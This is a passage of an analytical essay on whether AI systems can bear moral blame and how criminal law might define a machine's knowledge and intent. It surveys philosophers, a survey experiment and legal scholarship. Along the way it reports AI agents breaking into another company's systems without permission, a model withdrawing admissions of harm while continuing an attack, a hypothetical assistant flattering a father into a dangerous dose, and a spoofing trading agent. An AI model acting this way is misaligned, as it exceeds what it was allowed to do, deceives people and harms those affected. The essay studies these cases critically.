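Véliz explains why feeling might matter by imagining "moral zombies", creatures that behave exactly like people but experience nothing. A woman asks a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that it is responding to the woman's reason, since it has never felt pain. A robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping is likewise just following an instruction, because it has no idea what aching arms feel like. Someone who has never given birth can sympathize with a woman in labor, but only because they know what pain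 is like. Véliz thinks that for a system that feels nothing, values can at most be items on a list, perhaps with a numerical weight for each.

On this view, B could have the information that 10 millilitres may injure a child's liver, and the rule that injuring children is wrong, without understanding what is bad about injuring them.

The argument works better for some wrongs than for others. OpenAI's agents wronged Hugging Face by entering its systems without permission, and it's hard to see why an agent would need to have felt pain to understand what permission is. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, points out that concepts such as equality and democracy do not obviously depend on feelings either. Véliz could answer that understanding a rule is different from caring about it. She follows David Hume in holding that only feelings, not beliefs alone, can move anyone to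 act morally.

Semler replies that a desire does not have to feel like anything. On a popular account, also inspired by Hume, a desire is whatever combines with a belief to produce action. For example, someone can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without having any particular feeling about it. Semler argues that an entity could act, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand morality without having experiences. It would still need information to be available for reasoning and memory, which some philosophers call access consciousness. This requirement resembles the condition that a representation counts as knowledge only if the system can use it.

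Semler argues that AI systems could have these capacities, but does not claim that current ones do. To have a concept, for example, a system must be able to recombine it freely with others. A system that can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. Moral concepts presumably require more, including the ability to tell a moral rule from a convention.

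Véliz's 2021 claim that one can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons, now looks out of date. In Anthropic's reruns, Claude Opus 4.7 acted against a real company far less often after reading a notice that denied it access, though nobody had reprogrammed it. Véliz could say that the notice was just another instruction. Even if models do respond to reasons, they do so unreliably, since rewording a dilemma could change what the models did in the experiment by Libert and colleagues.

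Functionalists about morality hold that anything that acts like a moral agent is one. One of Véliz's two replies is that algorithms follow substitutes for moral reasons, and these substitutes fail in unfamiliar cases. For example, a program told never to make people cry would refuse to vaccinate a child. Modern models learn mostly from examples rather than explicit rules, but they can learn bad substitutes too. B seems to have learned to agree with people as a substitute for helping them.

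She also replies that if we mistakenly treat algorithms as moral agents, the people who build them will escape blame and grow careless. That is a good reason to hesitate before blaming a machine publicly, but it isn't evidence about whether the machine deserves blame, because a belief can have bad consequences and still be true.

### Knowing a rule without feeling its force

Psychopaths show little guilt or sympathy for their victims, but many are intelligent and can accurately report what other people consider right and wrong. If psychopaths still deserve blame, an AI system's lack of moral emotion might not excuse it either.

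The philosopher Neil Levy thinks psychopaths have an excuse. As Véliz reports his argument, they do not respond to moral reasons *as* moral reasons and are not responsible for being that way, so they are not full moral agents. Stuart and Kneer cite a later paper in which Levy argues that an agent can acquire a moral code without fully understanding what makes persons valuable or what it means to cause someone distress. A psychopath may know that hurting people is forbidden much as a tourist knows which side of the road to drive on.

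The philosopher Matthew Talbert takes the opposite view, arguing that psychopaths can deserve blame as long as they can weigh reasons and guide their behavior by their own judgments. If a man knowingly hurts a woman for money, he treats her suffering as less important than the money. She has good reason to resent that, even if he was never capable of seeing it her way. This is close to Scanlon's idea that blame responds to what an act means for other people.

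A defender of Levy could reply that people cannot dismiss a consideration whose importance they are unable to see. For example, a visitor who makes a gesture without realizing it is obscene is not showing contempt for anyone. But the visitor doesn't know that the gesture will offend, whereas the psychopath knows that his victim will suffer. Harman drew the same distinction between Anne, who thought the cyanide was sugar, and the slaveholder, who knew all the facts. Talbert's argument therefore seems strongest for psychopaths who understand what they are doing to someone. It does less to answer the complaint that blaming them is unfair because they did not choose to be unable to care.

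Levy would not consider B's knowledge of the rule enough for blame. For Talbert, the question is whether B *judged* the girl's safety to be less important than pleasing her father. The finding that the father's preference outweighed the danger is relevant evidence, but it doesn't settle this, because one reading can outweigh another in a thermostat with two sensors without the thermostat judging anything.

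Psychopaths are also an imperfect test of whether a system needs feelings, because they feel pleasure and pain. Véliz acknowledges this and argues that sentience is necessary for moral agency but not sufficient. She cites evidence that psychopaths who tolerate pain better tend to be more callous, which suggests that feeling pain helps people care about others' pain. This evidence doesn't show that a system with a very different design would have to learn concern in the same way.

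### Blaming companies

People already blame some things that have no feelings of their own. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) gives the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company that ran the ferry, but the courts found no individual responsible to a degree that matched the disaster. Some philosophers conclude that the company itself was to blame, not only the people who worked for it.

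List proposes three conditions that anything must meet to be fit to bear responsibility:

1. **Moral agency.** It can judge which of its options are right or wrong, and it can respond appropriately to those judgments.
2. **Knowledge.** It has the information it needs to make these judgments, or reasonable access to that information.
3. **Control.** It can choose between its options.

A company can meet the first condition through its ethics committee and compliance department. Outsiders can challenge a decision on moral grounds, and the company can justify or change it. List sees no reason in principle why an AI system could not do the same, although he thought in 2021 that existing systems fell short. He suggests that companies are a kind of AI system that runs on people instead of electronics.

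One difference between companies and AI systems is that the people on a company's ethics committee are conscious and can feel ashamed of what the company does. The company may respond to moral reasons only because these people do. List answers that it matters only whether the company as a whole responds to moral reasons, not how, and that an AI system would need another mechanism. This position is consistent, but someone who shares Véliz's view will think the committee members' feelings are an essential part of the mechanism, and the comparison with companies cannot settle that dispute.

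One advantage of List's conditions is that investigators can test for them. B has the knowledge by assumption. To test for control, researchers could check whether B would have answered 5 if the stakes had been higher or the father less insistent. Moral agency requires the capacity to make moral judgments and respond to them. A few of OpenAI's agents noted that the attack on Hugging Face was unethical and held back, which is some evidence of this capacity. Most agents that raised such concerns carried on, but that doesn't prove they lacked the capacity, since people often ignore their own moral judgments. The conditions don't specify how reliable a system's responses must be.

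They also narrow the difference between the two assistants. Having reasonable access to information counts, even without having the information itself, so if assistant A could have looked up the dose but didn't, it might meet the knowledge condition despite its sincere mistake.

### Whether a model commits itself to anything

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that today's language models can be responsible for anything. The argument applies to transformers, the type of neural network behind most of these models, and goes as follows:

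1. Only an agent whose actions express commitments can be morally responsible. Someone who deliberately deceives a friend has taken a stance that they can defend or disown. Someone who knocks a friend over during an epileptic seizure has not.
2. Commitment requires states that mean something to the agent itself, and the ability to regard an action as one's own.
3. An agent of this kind has free will in the sense that matters for responsibility.
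4. Transformers lack both of the things that commitment requires.
5. So transformers are not morally responsible for what they produce.

Keshet explains the idea of meaning in the second step by comparing a person with a thermometer. When someone sees a dog and thinks "There is a dog in the yard", the thought is about the dog for the person who has it. A thermometer's display of 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way. The person is mistaken if there is no dog, but a thermometer that shows 22°C when the temperature is 18°C is broken rather than mistaken.

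The title refers to the partly random way software usually picks a model's next word, which means the same question can get different answers. Keshet argues that this variation is not choice, because randomness doesn't make anyone the author of an act. That is surely right, but it doesn't address the most interesting part of B's behavior. Even without randomness, if the software always picked the most probable word, B could still answer 5 to a neutral parent and 10 to this father.

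The argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth step. Keshet supports it by saying that models learn statistical patterns in text and have no contact with what the words refer to. That describes the first stage of training better than a finished agent. Developers also train models on the results of the models' own outputs, and an agent that runs a command receives the result. Herrmann and Levinstein's reply to skeptics about belief applies here too, since what a system was trained to do doesn't determine how it does it.

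Keshet's claim about commitment is harder to answer. A model may say that people ought to keep their promises, then justify breaking one in another conversation, without treating either statement as binding. Claude Mythos 5 similarly tended to withdraw its admissions that it might be causing harm when Anthropic's researchers asked why it was continuing its attack. People backtrack too, but others can remind them of what they said and hold them to it, whereas a model often begins its next conversation with no record of the last one.

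Fenoglio also denies that language models make commitments, and treats commitment as a position in a social practice, not a capability. Those who hold that position can face sanctions, and they bear the consequences when others stop accepting their word. A language model does not hold such a position now, but new institutions might be able to give it one.

If so, whether to blame machines is partly a decision about how to treat them. Behdadi and Munthe (2020) recommend this approach. They would ask how far to include an artificial system in practices that normally assume responsible participants, rather than whether it is truly a moral agent. Véliz finds this unsatisfying because people need to know who must answer for a harm. But that is also a practical concern, so the two approaches may be closer than they look.

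### The responsibility gap

If nobody can properly blame B, it may be hard to find anyone who deserves all the blame that seems due for the harm. Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap" in 2004. List quotes his argument that the manufacturers and operators of machines that learn cannot, even in principle, predict what the machines will do, and so cannot be responsible for it. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept the gap.

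Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. If a weapon chooses its own targets and kills the wrong people, blaming the officer who deployed it means blaming him for something he couldn't control. Sparrow thought blaming the weapon made no sense, because nobody can punish it. He concluded that using such weapons would be unfair either to the officer or to the potential victims.

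Neither argument considers whether the machine knew what it was doing, but a definition by Johannes Himmelreich, which List adopts, shows how that could matter. There is a responsibility gap when three things are true:

- Something that can act, but cannot bear responsibility, does a certain thing.
- Nobody else is fully responsible for it.
- A normal human who had done it would have been responsible.

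If a human pharmacist in A's place sincerely believed, through no fault of his own, that the dose was 10, he would not be to blame, so no blame is missing in A's case. A pharmacist in B's place, who knew that 10 was dangerous and recommended it to please the father, would plainly be to blame. If nobody behind either assistant is fully responsible, then B's case has a gap and A's does not. An AI system that knows it is doing harm can therefore create a gap where the same harm done in ignorance would be only an accident.

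There will not always be a responsibility gap, because the people behind the machine may be responsible. If B's developers knew that it told users what they wanted to hear, they took a known risk. Stuart and Kneer cite the philosopher Alex Leveringhaus, who holds that users of an AI system are responsible for what it causes insofar as they knowingly ran a risk. List also doubts that unpredictability alone excuses anyone. The gap is likely to be widest when a system acts against what it knows in a way that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) raises an extreme version of the problem by asking whether an agent that rewrites its own program could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it.

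A gap in human responsibility does not show that the AI system is to blame. List points out that when a hurricane does enormous damage and few people are at fault, nobody concludes that the hurricane is responsible. He proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is fit to bear responsibility or someone else has agreed to take it on. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published comment on his paper, objects that requiring "moral" AI is too demanding, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality.

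### How people judge a robot that knew

Sparrow wrote that people "typically baulk" at the idea of a morally responsible machine. Stuart and Kneer tested this psychological claim with 513 people in the United States. Each person read one of 12 versions of a story about Jarvis, who manages potato fields for a farming company and uses a new fertilizer that pollutes the local groundwater. Jarvis was a human employee, a subcontracting company, or a robot with artificial intelligence "which can make its own decisions". The story stated either that Jarvis knew about the pollution or that Jarvis did not. It ended either with a dry season in which many people became seriously ill or with heavy rain that diluted the fertilizer so that nobody was hurt.

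Participants used seven-point scales to rate how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and how much they agreed that Jarvis "knew" he would pollute the groundwater and "wanted" to. The table shows how much of the variation in each rating each factor explained, excluding variation explained by the other factors.

| Rating | Whether Jarvis knew | Human, company or robot | Whether people became ill |
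|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 19% | under 1% | 2% |
| Blame | 22% | 4% | under 1% |
| "Knew" | 57% | under 1% | under 1% |
| "Wanted" | 13% | under 1% | under 1% |

Knowledge mattered most in every row, and it raised the ratings of wrongness by about as much for the robot as for the human and the company. People blamed the company about as much as the human. They blamed the robot somewhat less than either in three of the four combinations of knowledge and outcome, but when it knew about the pollution, the robot's average blame rating was still above the middle of the scale. These results differed from what Stuart and Kneer predicted in their preprint, which was that people would blame the human most, the company less and the robot least.

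The researchers describe what they measured as recklessness, but they did not ask about it separately. They asked whether Jarvis knew that the fertilizer would pollute the water. Under the Model Penal Code, an informed Jarvis would be acting knowingly with respect to the pollution but might be only reckless about the illness, which depended on the weather. People were willing to say the robot knew a fact, which is a slightly weaker claim than saying it consciously disregarded a risk to human health.

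People also blamed the robot less when its fertilizer made people ill than when it did no harm, whereas Cushman had found that human characters received more blame when harm occurred. Stuart and Kneer suggest that when there are real victims, people want to hold a human responsible and so play down the robot's guilt. That is plausible, but the effect needs confirming, because it was only just statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution and not significant when the robot did not know.

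The researchers next checked whether people meant "knew" literally. On a second screen, participants rated four statements side by side: that Jarvis knew, that Jarvis "knew" in quotation marks, that Jarvis had information, and that Jarvis was aware. If people credited the robot with knowledge only as a figure of speech, they should have preferred "knew" in quotation marks or "had information" for the robot. But the wording made little difference, and no more for the robot than for the human or the company.

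Stuart and Kneer conclude that participants really attributed knowledge to the robot. Their result counts against the idea that people withdraw the claim as soon as they see a more cautious alternative. But half the participants had already read in the story that Jarvis "knows this", so their agreement may show only that they accepted the story. Someone who thinks a machine's knowledge is only stored information could also agree with all four statements. Asking people to choose the single best description, or to explain what they meant, would have been a stricter test.

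None of this could show that a robot deserves blame. Stuart and Kneer acknowledge that people may simply be wrong about machines. In one explanation they consider, people treat a robot as having goals because doing so is convenient, then start to attribute a mind to it, and then judge it as they would judge anyone with that mind. If so, people's willingness to blame the robot rests on an error.

The findings still cast doubt on any philosophical argument that starts from the claim that nobody would seriously blame a machine. They also help predict how the public, and perhaps jurors, would react to evidence that a system knew it was doing harm. Such evidence would probably lead people to blame the system more. That could be a problem for its victims, because earlier research that Stuart and Kneer cite found that the more people blame an AI system, the less they blame its owners, users and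 designers.

### When knowledge would decide the matter

Whether the discovery that B knew should change anyone's view of its blameworthiness depends on which account of blame is right.

Knowledge is decisive on Talbert's account, provided that B can make judgments about reasons. A sincerely thought a dose of 10 was safe, so its answer showed no disregard for the girl, while B's did. Knowledge could also be decisive on List's account, but only if both systems have moral agency and control and the ignorant one had no reasonable way to find out the dose.

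Himma, Véliz and Levy hold that knowledge is necessary for blame but not enough. Depending on the view, B would also need consciousness, the capacity for pleasure and pain, or an understanding of why other people matter. Someone who accepts one of these views and thinks that B doesn't meet its further requirement should blame neither assistant, however clear the evidence of what B represented.

On the remaining accounts, B's knowledge is irrelevant. Floridi and Sanders would hold both assistants accountable for crossing the same threshold. Keshet would hold neither responsible, because neither can make a commitment. Fenoglio would agree as long as no institution gives them the standing to make one.

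An assessor who writes that B is to blame because it knew has therefore left out a premise. The assessor can find that B knew without relying on that premise, but needs it to blame B, and so should state it and say what evidence there is that B satisfies it.

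## Writing an AI system's state of mind into law

A court could convict a machine without first deciding whether it deserves moral blame. Courts already convict companies, and a legislature could define knowledge and intention for machines too. Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, give an example of the gap in the law that such definitions might fill. In their example, an AI system buys class materials for Harvard students. It learns from online discussions of engineering projects to order radioactive material, which kills several students. The programmers took reasonable care and could not have foreseen this, so no human has committed a crime.

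### Three ways to convict someone

The best-known proposal comes from Hallevy (2010), in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*, which sets out three models.

In the first, perpetration via another, a person uses an AI system to commit a crime, much as an adult might use a five-year-old to deliver drugs. The system is an innocent instrument, and the programmer or user is guilty.

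The natural-probable-consequence model covers crimes that the programmer or user did not plan but should have foreseen. Abbott and Sarch quote Hallevy's two versions of the model. In the first, someone is negligent in building or using a system for a lawful purpose, and it commits a crime. In the second, someone uses a system to commit one crime and it commits another. Kingston (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability*, repeats Hallevy's example of a factory robot that classifies a worker as a threat to its mission and kills him by pushing him into a machine.

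Under the direct liability model, the AI system itself is guilty if it meets every element of the offense. Speeding is a strict liability offense, so on Kingston's reading of Hallevy, a court might convict a self-driving car without considering the car's state of mind.

The first two models depend only on what a human knew or should have known, so a court applying them would convict nobody for the radioactive deliveries. Direct liability might allow a conviction, but for most serious offenses the court would have to find that the machine had mens rea.

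### Tests for belief, purpose and knowledge

*AI Systems Under Criminal Law* (Lagioia and Sartor, 2019) defines mental states by their function. A system believes that a patient has an allergy if the allergy led it to adopt an internal state that helps make it behave as the allergy requires. A goal is a state that makes the system tend toward a result, and that the system drops or changes once it achieves the result. An intention is a plan that the system has committed to carry out.

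They compare two medical robots that each kill a patient with a drug. One has no information about the patient's allergy. The other knows that the drug will be fatal and gives it anyway, perhaps to avoid an expensive treatment. Acting "as the allergy requires" has to mean acting in a way that makes sense given both the allergy and the robot's goals. If it meant simply avoiding the drug, the second robot would count as ignorant of the allergy.

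These definitions are easiest to apply to software that stores its beliefs, goals and plans separately. Suppose such a shopping program has 15 minutes to find the lowest price for a song. It records which seller is cheapest and then selects a plan to buy from that seller, so an investigator could identify both the belief and the intention. Agents built on language models don't have such labelled stores, so an investigator would have to look for states that function as beliefs, goals and plans.

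Abbott and Sarch rely more on behavior. Under their test, a system acts with the purpose of causing an outcome if it guides its conduct to make that outcome more likely, by looking for ways to bring it about and adjusting to obstacles. They imagine a self-driving car that hits pedestrians to reduce the shadows on the street, because fewer shadows improve its other driving scores. They suspect that the car hits people purposely, as a means to its other goals.

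Their test for knowledge builds on the Model Penal Code's standard of practical certainty. A system knows a fact if it has enough of the following dispositions:

- It answers yes when asked whether the fact is practically certain.
- It revises its plans when it learns that the fact is not practically certain.
- It otherwise behaves as if the fact were practically certain.

A system aware only of a substantial risk would be reckless. Abbott and Sarch offer these tests as sketches of what a court might use, not as complete definitions.

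### Ashton's definitions of intent

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, works mainly from English and American criminal law. By these definitions, an algorithm directly intends a result of its act if it meets four conditions:

1. It could have acted differently.
2. It is capable of observing or inferring the result.
3. By its own estimate, the act could cause the result.
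4. It aims at the result, or it had an alternative that it estimated was less likely to cause the result.

The result doesn't have to be likely. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill. An algorithm also directly intends any intermediate result that its plan needs to succeed.

Oblique intent covers side effects that an algorithm estimates are almost certain to follow, either from its act alone or from the act together with the result it intends. Ashton illustrates the second possibility with a man who puts an unreliable bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. Suppose the bomb has a one-in-ten chance of exploding. The man's act will probably not kill anyone, but if the plane blows up as he intends, the passengers are almost certain to die, so he obliquely intends their deaths.

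### A trading agent that is 97% confident

Suppose a trading agent must buy shares cheaply. It places large orders to sell, which it plans to cancel before anyone accepts them. It predicts with 97% confidence that other traders will take these orders as a sign of real supply and lower their prices. The agent will gain $10,000 if they do and lose $1,000 if they don't. Placing orders like these is called spoofing, and Ashton uses it as an example of an offense partly defined by intent. Traders may cancel orders for ordinary reasons, so a court that can't find intent in a machine may be unable to show that the agent did anything illegal.

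Abbott and Sarch's test for purpose and Ashton's definition of direct intent would probably give the same result for this agent. A court applying Abbott and Sarch's test would ask whether the agent monitors prices and adjusts its orders to keep misleading other traders, for example by placing larger orders when nobody reacts. Under Ashton's definition, the agent directly intends to mislead other traders because its plan can't make money otherwise. That would be true even if the agent had put its chance of success at 10%.

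Suppose another agent buys a large number of shares and plans to keep them because it expects their price to rise. It is also 97% confident that the purchase will mislead the market, because it predicts that other traders will wrongly take it as a sign of a takeover. But it expects to make the same profit whether or not they are misled.

The definitions give different results for this second agent. It does nothing to encourage the mistake, so under Abbott and Sarch's test it has no purpose to mislead. But it meets Ashton's fourth condition, because it would have been less likely to mislead anyone if it had bought nothing. Under Ashton's definition, an honest buyer therefore directly intends to mislead the market.

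That seems wrong, because the same condition would make the bomber directly intend the passengers' deaths, which Ashton treats as obliquely intended. A self-driving car would also directly intend any accident it foresaw as a remote possibility, since it could have stayed parked. Ashton defends the condition by pointing out that courts infer a person's aim from what he did, such as firing a loaded gun at someone's head. This is a sensible rule of evidence, but a definition of intent should probably count only alternatives that would have served the agent's legitimate goals about as well.

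Whether the second agent *knowingly* or *obliquely* misled the market depends on whether 97% counts as "practically certain" or "almost certain". Neither proposal sets a number. The answer could also depend on how the prosecutor frames the charge. If the agent makes two such purchases with independent outcomes, each has a 97% chance of misleading the market, but the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.03², or 99.91%.

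Abbott and Sarch's test for knowledge gives an odd result for the spoofing agent. The agent's expected gain is (0.97 × $10,000) − (0.03 × $1,000), or $9,670. If it learned that its chance of misleading the market was only 50%, it would still expect to gain $4,500, so it would not revise its plan, which counts against finding that it knew. An agent willing to deceive people at poor odds would therefore seem to know less than one that deceives them only when it is nearly sure to succeed. A court could reduce this problem by looking for smaller adjustments, such as a lower profit forecast.

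### Judging conduct instead

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, think courts should not look for a machine's intentions. They argue that current AI programs do not have intentions as humans do, so if liability depended on intention, people could escape liability by using a program. Instead, they propose that the law could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a human would be liable only for acting purposely, knowingly or recklessly, the law could also require reasonable care from the people who design, maintain and use the program.

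Part of Ayres and Balkin's case doesn't depend on whether machines have mental states. They argue that the best reason for making legal responsibility depend on what a person was really thinking is to protect human freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, for example, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a person can be convicted of making online threats only if he understood that he was putting others in fear. Otherwise, people might censor themselves to avoid prosecution. A program has no liberty to protect and will not be frightened into silence, so they see no reason to give it the same protection.

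Liability can still frighten an AI system's developer. A company that was liable for every false statement about a politician might stop its chatbot from discussing politicians at all, which would be a loss to the chatbot's users. Ayres and Balkin reply that the law does not protect someone who knowingly defames a public figure just because other people want to listen. That reply doesn't address honest mistakes. Their standard of reasonable care offers stronger protection, because a careful developer would not be liable for every error.

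The two replacements give different results for the trading agents. If the law presumed that both agents intended what they could foresee, it would treat the honest buyer as intending to deceive. Ashton's fourth condition has the same problem. The standard of reasonable care separates the two agents more sensibly. A careful firm would not let its agent place orders just to move the price and then cancel them, but it could reasonably let an agent buy shares to keep.

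### What a court could prove

Lagioia and Sartor consider three ways to prove a machine's intent: examining its internal workings, asking it to report on them, and drawing presumptions from its behavior. Each has problems. The system may have changed since the act, nobody may be able to interpret its workings, or it may lie when asked about them.

The prosecutor's job is fairly easy if the trading agent has a separate forecasting program that recorded "0.97" before each order. It is much harder if the figure appears only in a language model's chain of thought, because a model's own estimates can change when it is questioned, as Claude Mythos 5's did.

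An advantage of the dispositions Abbott and Sarch describe is that investigators can test some of them by resampling. They could rerun the agent from just before it placed the order, tell it that other traders would probably not be misled, and see what changed. The agent's disposition to answer yes when questioned is weaker evidence, because the question itself may prompt the answer. Abbott and Sarch accept that an inquiry into a machine's purpose would need difficult expert testimony and could be too expensive.

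Under a standard of reasonable care, the court would look at how the firm designed, tested and supervised the agent. This evidence is usually easier to understand but may not settle the case. Abbott and Sarch warn that a defect in a complex AI system can be hard to prove, and that a system can cause harm without being defective.

A court that considered only reasonable care might also miss an important difference between the two medical robots. It could find their makers equally careless, although one robot lacked information and the other used its information to kill. Lagioia and Sartor think these failures call for different responses.

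### Designing a system to avoid the test

A firm could avoid a finding of knowledge by building a trading agent that never predicts the effects of its orders. Some AI systems learn by trial and error which actions bring rewards, without explicitly predicting what those actions will cause, and Ashton notes that such systems have mastered a variety of games. An agent trained this way could learn to place and cancel large orders because doing so had been profitable before. It would have no estimate of 97%, so it might not meet Ashton's third condition.

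A firm could also use a forecasting program that never reports a probability above 80%. Ashton suggests that an algorithm might deliberately narrow its future choices to one, so that it would have no alternative when it acted.

Abbott and Sarch's test for purpose is harder to avoid. If an agent places larger orders whenever other traders fail to react, it is guiding its conduct toward misleading them, even if it never calculates a probability.

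Legal tests of what an AI system knew could also discourage firms from making their systems safer. As Lagioia and Sartor point out, preventing accidental harm requires either limiting what a system can do or making it better at predicting side effects. If a recorded prediction could turn an accident into a crime, firms would have a reason to remove the part of the system that makes such predictions. A court might treat the removal as willful blindness, but the guilty state of mind would then belong to the people who removed that part.

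Under a standard of reasonable care, removing the predictions would give a firm no protection and might itself be careless. Firms could still try to do as little as possible. For copyright, Ayres and Balkin suggest a safe harbor, a rule that protects companies if they take certain reasonable steps, such as filtering out copied text. If lawmakers wrote a similar rule for trading, a firm could follow every step while its agent found a kind of deception the rule did not cover.

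### What punishing a machine would achieve

Punishing an AI system could mean switching it off or reprogramming it. Abbott and Sarch doubt that this would deter that system or other AI systems, because developers don't design them to respond to criminal penalties. Punishment could deter developers, owners and users, who would lose the income from a valuable system. But fining those people could have much the same effect without prosecuting the system.

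Developers could build systems that do take penalties into account. Lagioia and Sartor think a system could have the capacities needed for criminal responsibility if it understood the facts, the rules and the penalties, even without moral motivation. They compare such a system to psychopaths, whom courts generally hold responsible. They also warn that it might break any rule when that was profitable. If the spoofing agent expected to gain $9,670 and had a one-in-ten chance of being caught, it would expect to profit if the fine was less than $96,700.

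The agent would respond to the fine only if its developer had designed or trained it to. The developer could instead have stopped it from placing deceptive orders, which Abbott and Sarch suggest may be more effective. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) likewise proposes designing AI agents to obey human laws.

Punishment can also express condemnation. Abbott and Sarch discuss Christina Mulligan's argument that taking revenge on a robot may give its victims psychological satisfaction. They recognize this benefit but worry that punishing robots would give in to mob justice and suggest that a machine is a responsible actor like a human being. They also fear that if the law treated AI systems as persons, the systems would gradually acquire rights, as companies have. They conclude that there is a coherent case for punishing AI, but that modest changes to the criminal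 law for people, perhaps with wider civil liability, would be better.

Making an AI system a legal person might not give courts anyone useful to punish either. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes Shruti Rajagopalan's argument that nonhuman legal persons, such as corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, have always acted through human officeholders. Courts can question, prosecute and replace those people, but an AI agent may have no identifiable human in that position.

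### What courts and lawmakers have done

In one early case, the prosecutor's decision depended on the conduct of the people behind a program, not on what the program knew. In 2014, artists in Switzerland gave a program called the Random Darknet Shopper $100 a week in bitcoin to buy random items from an illegal online market. It bought ecstasy pills, among other things, and the authorities seized it. According to Lagioia and Sartor, the prosecutor dropped the case because the public interest in the artwork justified the artists' possession of the drugs.

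*Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a contract dispute in Singapore, raised the question of knowledge more directly. After a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange, a trading program sold at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange cancelled the trades and argued that the seller knew the buyers had made a mistake. Ashton reports that the Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer knew when he set the price, nine months before the trades, because the program always gave the same output for the same input. The court found no proof that he knew buyers would accept the price only by mistake, so the exchange lost. That reasoning would be hard to apply to an agent that had learned its own strategy.

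Rules that ignore the machine's state of mind are already in use. Ayres and Balkin cite a Connecticut statute under which electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew about it. The Canadian tribunal that held an airline liable for its chatbot's false information took a similar approach.

The European Parliament went further in a 2017 report, which asked the European Commission to consider a form of "electronic personality" for robots, mainly to deal with civil liability. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter. In December 2023, US senators John Kennedy and Mark Warner introduced a bill closer to Ayres and Balkin's approach. For securities violations involving AI, it would replace the requirement of a guilty state of mind with strict liability, unless the person responsible had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violation. Under that rule, the firm behind the spoofing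 agent could be liable whether its agent was 97% confident or had made no prediction.

The law apparently had no settled test for machine intent in May 2026, since scholars were still proposing ways to identify it. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) offers factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the system a legal person.

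## Judging the people and companies behind the system

Courts dealt with harm by things they couldn't punish long before AI systems existed. When a dog hurts someone, the victim sues the owner, and the result may depend on what the owner knew about the dog.

Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a lawyers' guide to criminal liability for generative AI, describes the extreme case of Marjorie Knoller, who kept two large, aggressive dogs with her husband in a California apartment building. In about 30 incidents, the dogs were out of control or threatened people and other dogs. Neighbors and professionals advised her to muzzle and train them, and she admitted that she wasn't strong enough to control them. She kept walking them unmuzzled until they killed a neighbor in the hallway. A jury convicted her of murder, and the California Supreme Court later held that the charge required her to be aware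 that she was endangering someone's life.

It made no difference whether the dogs understood what they were doing. Likewise, someone judging assistant B's developer should begin with what the developer knew about B. The finding that B represented 5 millilitres as the correct dose counts against the developer only if it shows what the developer knew or should have found out, or if there is some legal reason to treat B's information as the developer's own.

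### How a developer can come to know

Suppose an employee tests B before release and reports that it confirmed the dose in 30 of 1,000 conversations with parents who favored a dangerous one. The developer then has actual knowledge of the problem, even though it has never heard of this father. It can also learn of the problem after release if someone reads the logs.

Knowledge of a danger does not guarantee a conviction. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people. They argued that executives had known about the design flaw and left it alone to save money, but the jury acquitted the company. When a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device.

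The law treats people as knowing what a reasonable person in their position would have known, which is called constructive knowledge. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, cite the American rule that a seller is responsible for knowing what reasonable testing would reveal. Researchers have published many tests for sycophancy, so a developer that released a medical chatbot without running one would have trouble arguing that nobody could have known the chatbot was sycophantic.

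A company can also know things through its employees. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to combine what different employees knew. Suppose one of the developer's engineers knows that B tends to agree with users, and a salesman knows that parents ask B about doses. Neither sees the danger, but a court could treat the company as knowing both facts.

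It is fairer to treat a company as knowing everything its departments know than to pool the knowledge of a group of AI agents in the same way. The company decides who shares information with whom, and could otherwise protect itself by keeping its departments apart.

Under this rule, an employee's knowledge that 10 millilitres is dangerous could count as the developer's, but B's would not. Mukherjee and Chang point out that an agent, in the legal sense, is a person who has consented to act on someone else's behalf. B is not a legal person and can't consent to anything.

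The developer could also be willfully blind, if it strongly suspected that B flattered users and cancelled the test to avoid confirming it.

A company's knowledge counts for less when a user commits the crime. A company that knows some customers are breaking the law is generally not their accomplice unless it intends to help them. Just Security contrasts two prosecutions. Staff at Backpage, a classified advertising site, rewrote prostitution ads to disguise them and coached advertisers on getting past the site's moderators. Three of its officers were convicted at trial. FedEx shipped drugs for illegal online pharmacies, allegedly after repeated official warnings, but gave them the same service as its other customers. The government dropped that case four days into the trial. A developer that knows some people will use its model for fraud looks more like FedEx, unless it adapts the model for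 them.

### Treating a system's predictions as foresight

Mukherjee and Chang want courts to make more use of what is inside the system. They imagine a user who asks an AI agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot creates other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. No one can sue the agents. The user asked for something lawful, and the developer sold a general-purpose tool, so each can blame the system for the copying.

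Mukherjee and Chang propose a legal fiction, something the law treats as true for a practical purpose, as when it treats a company as a person. A court would analyze the system as if it had intentions and foresight, but only to learn about the people who made and used it. The table shows what Mukherjee and Chang would look for.

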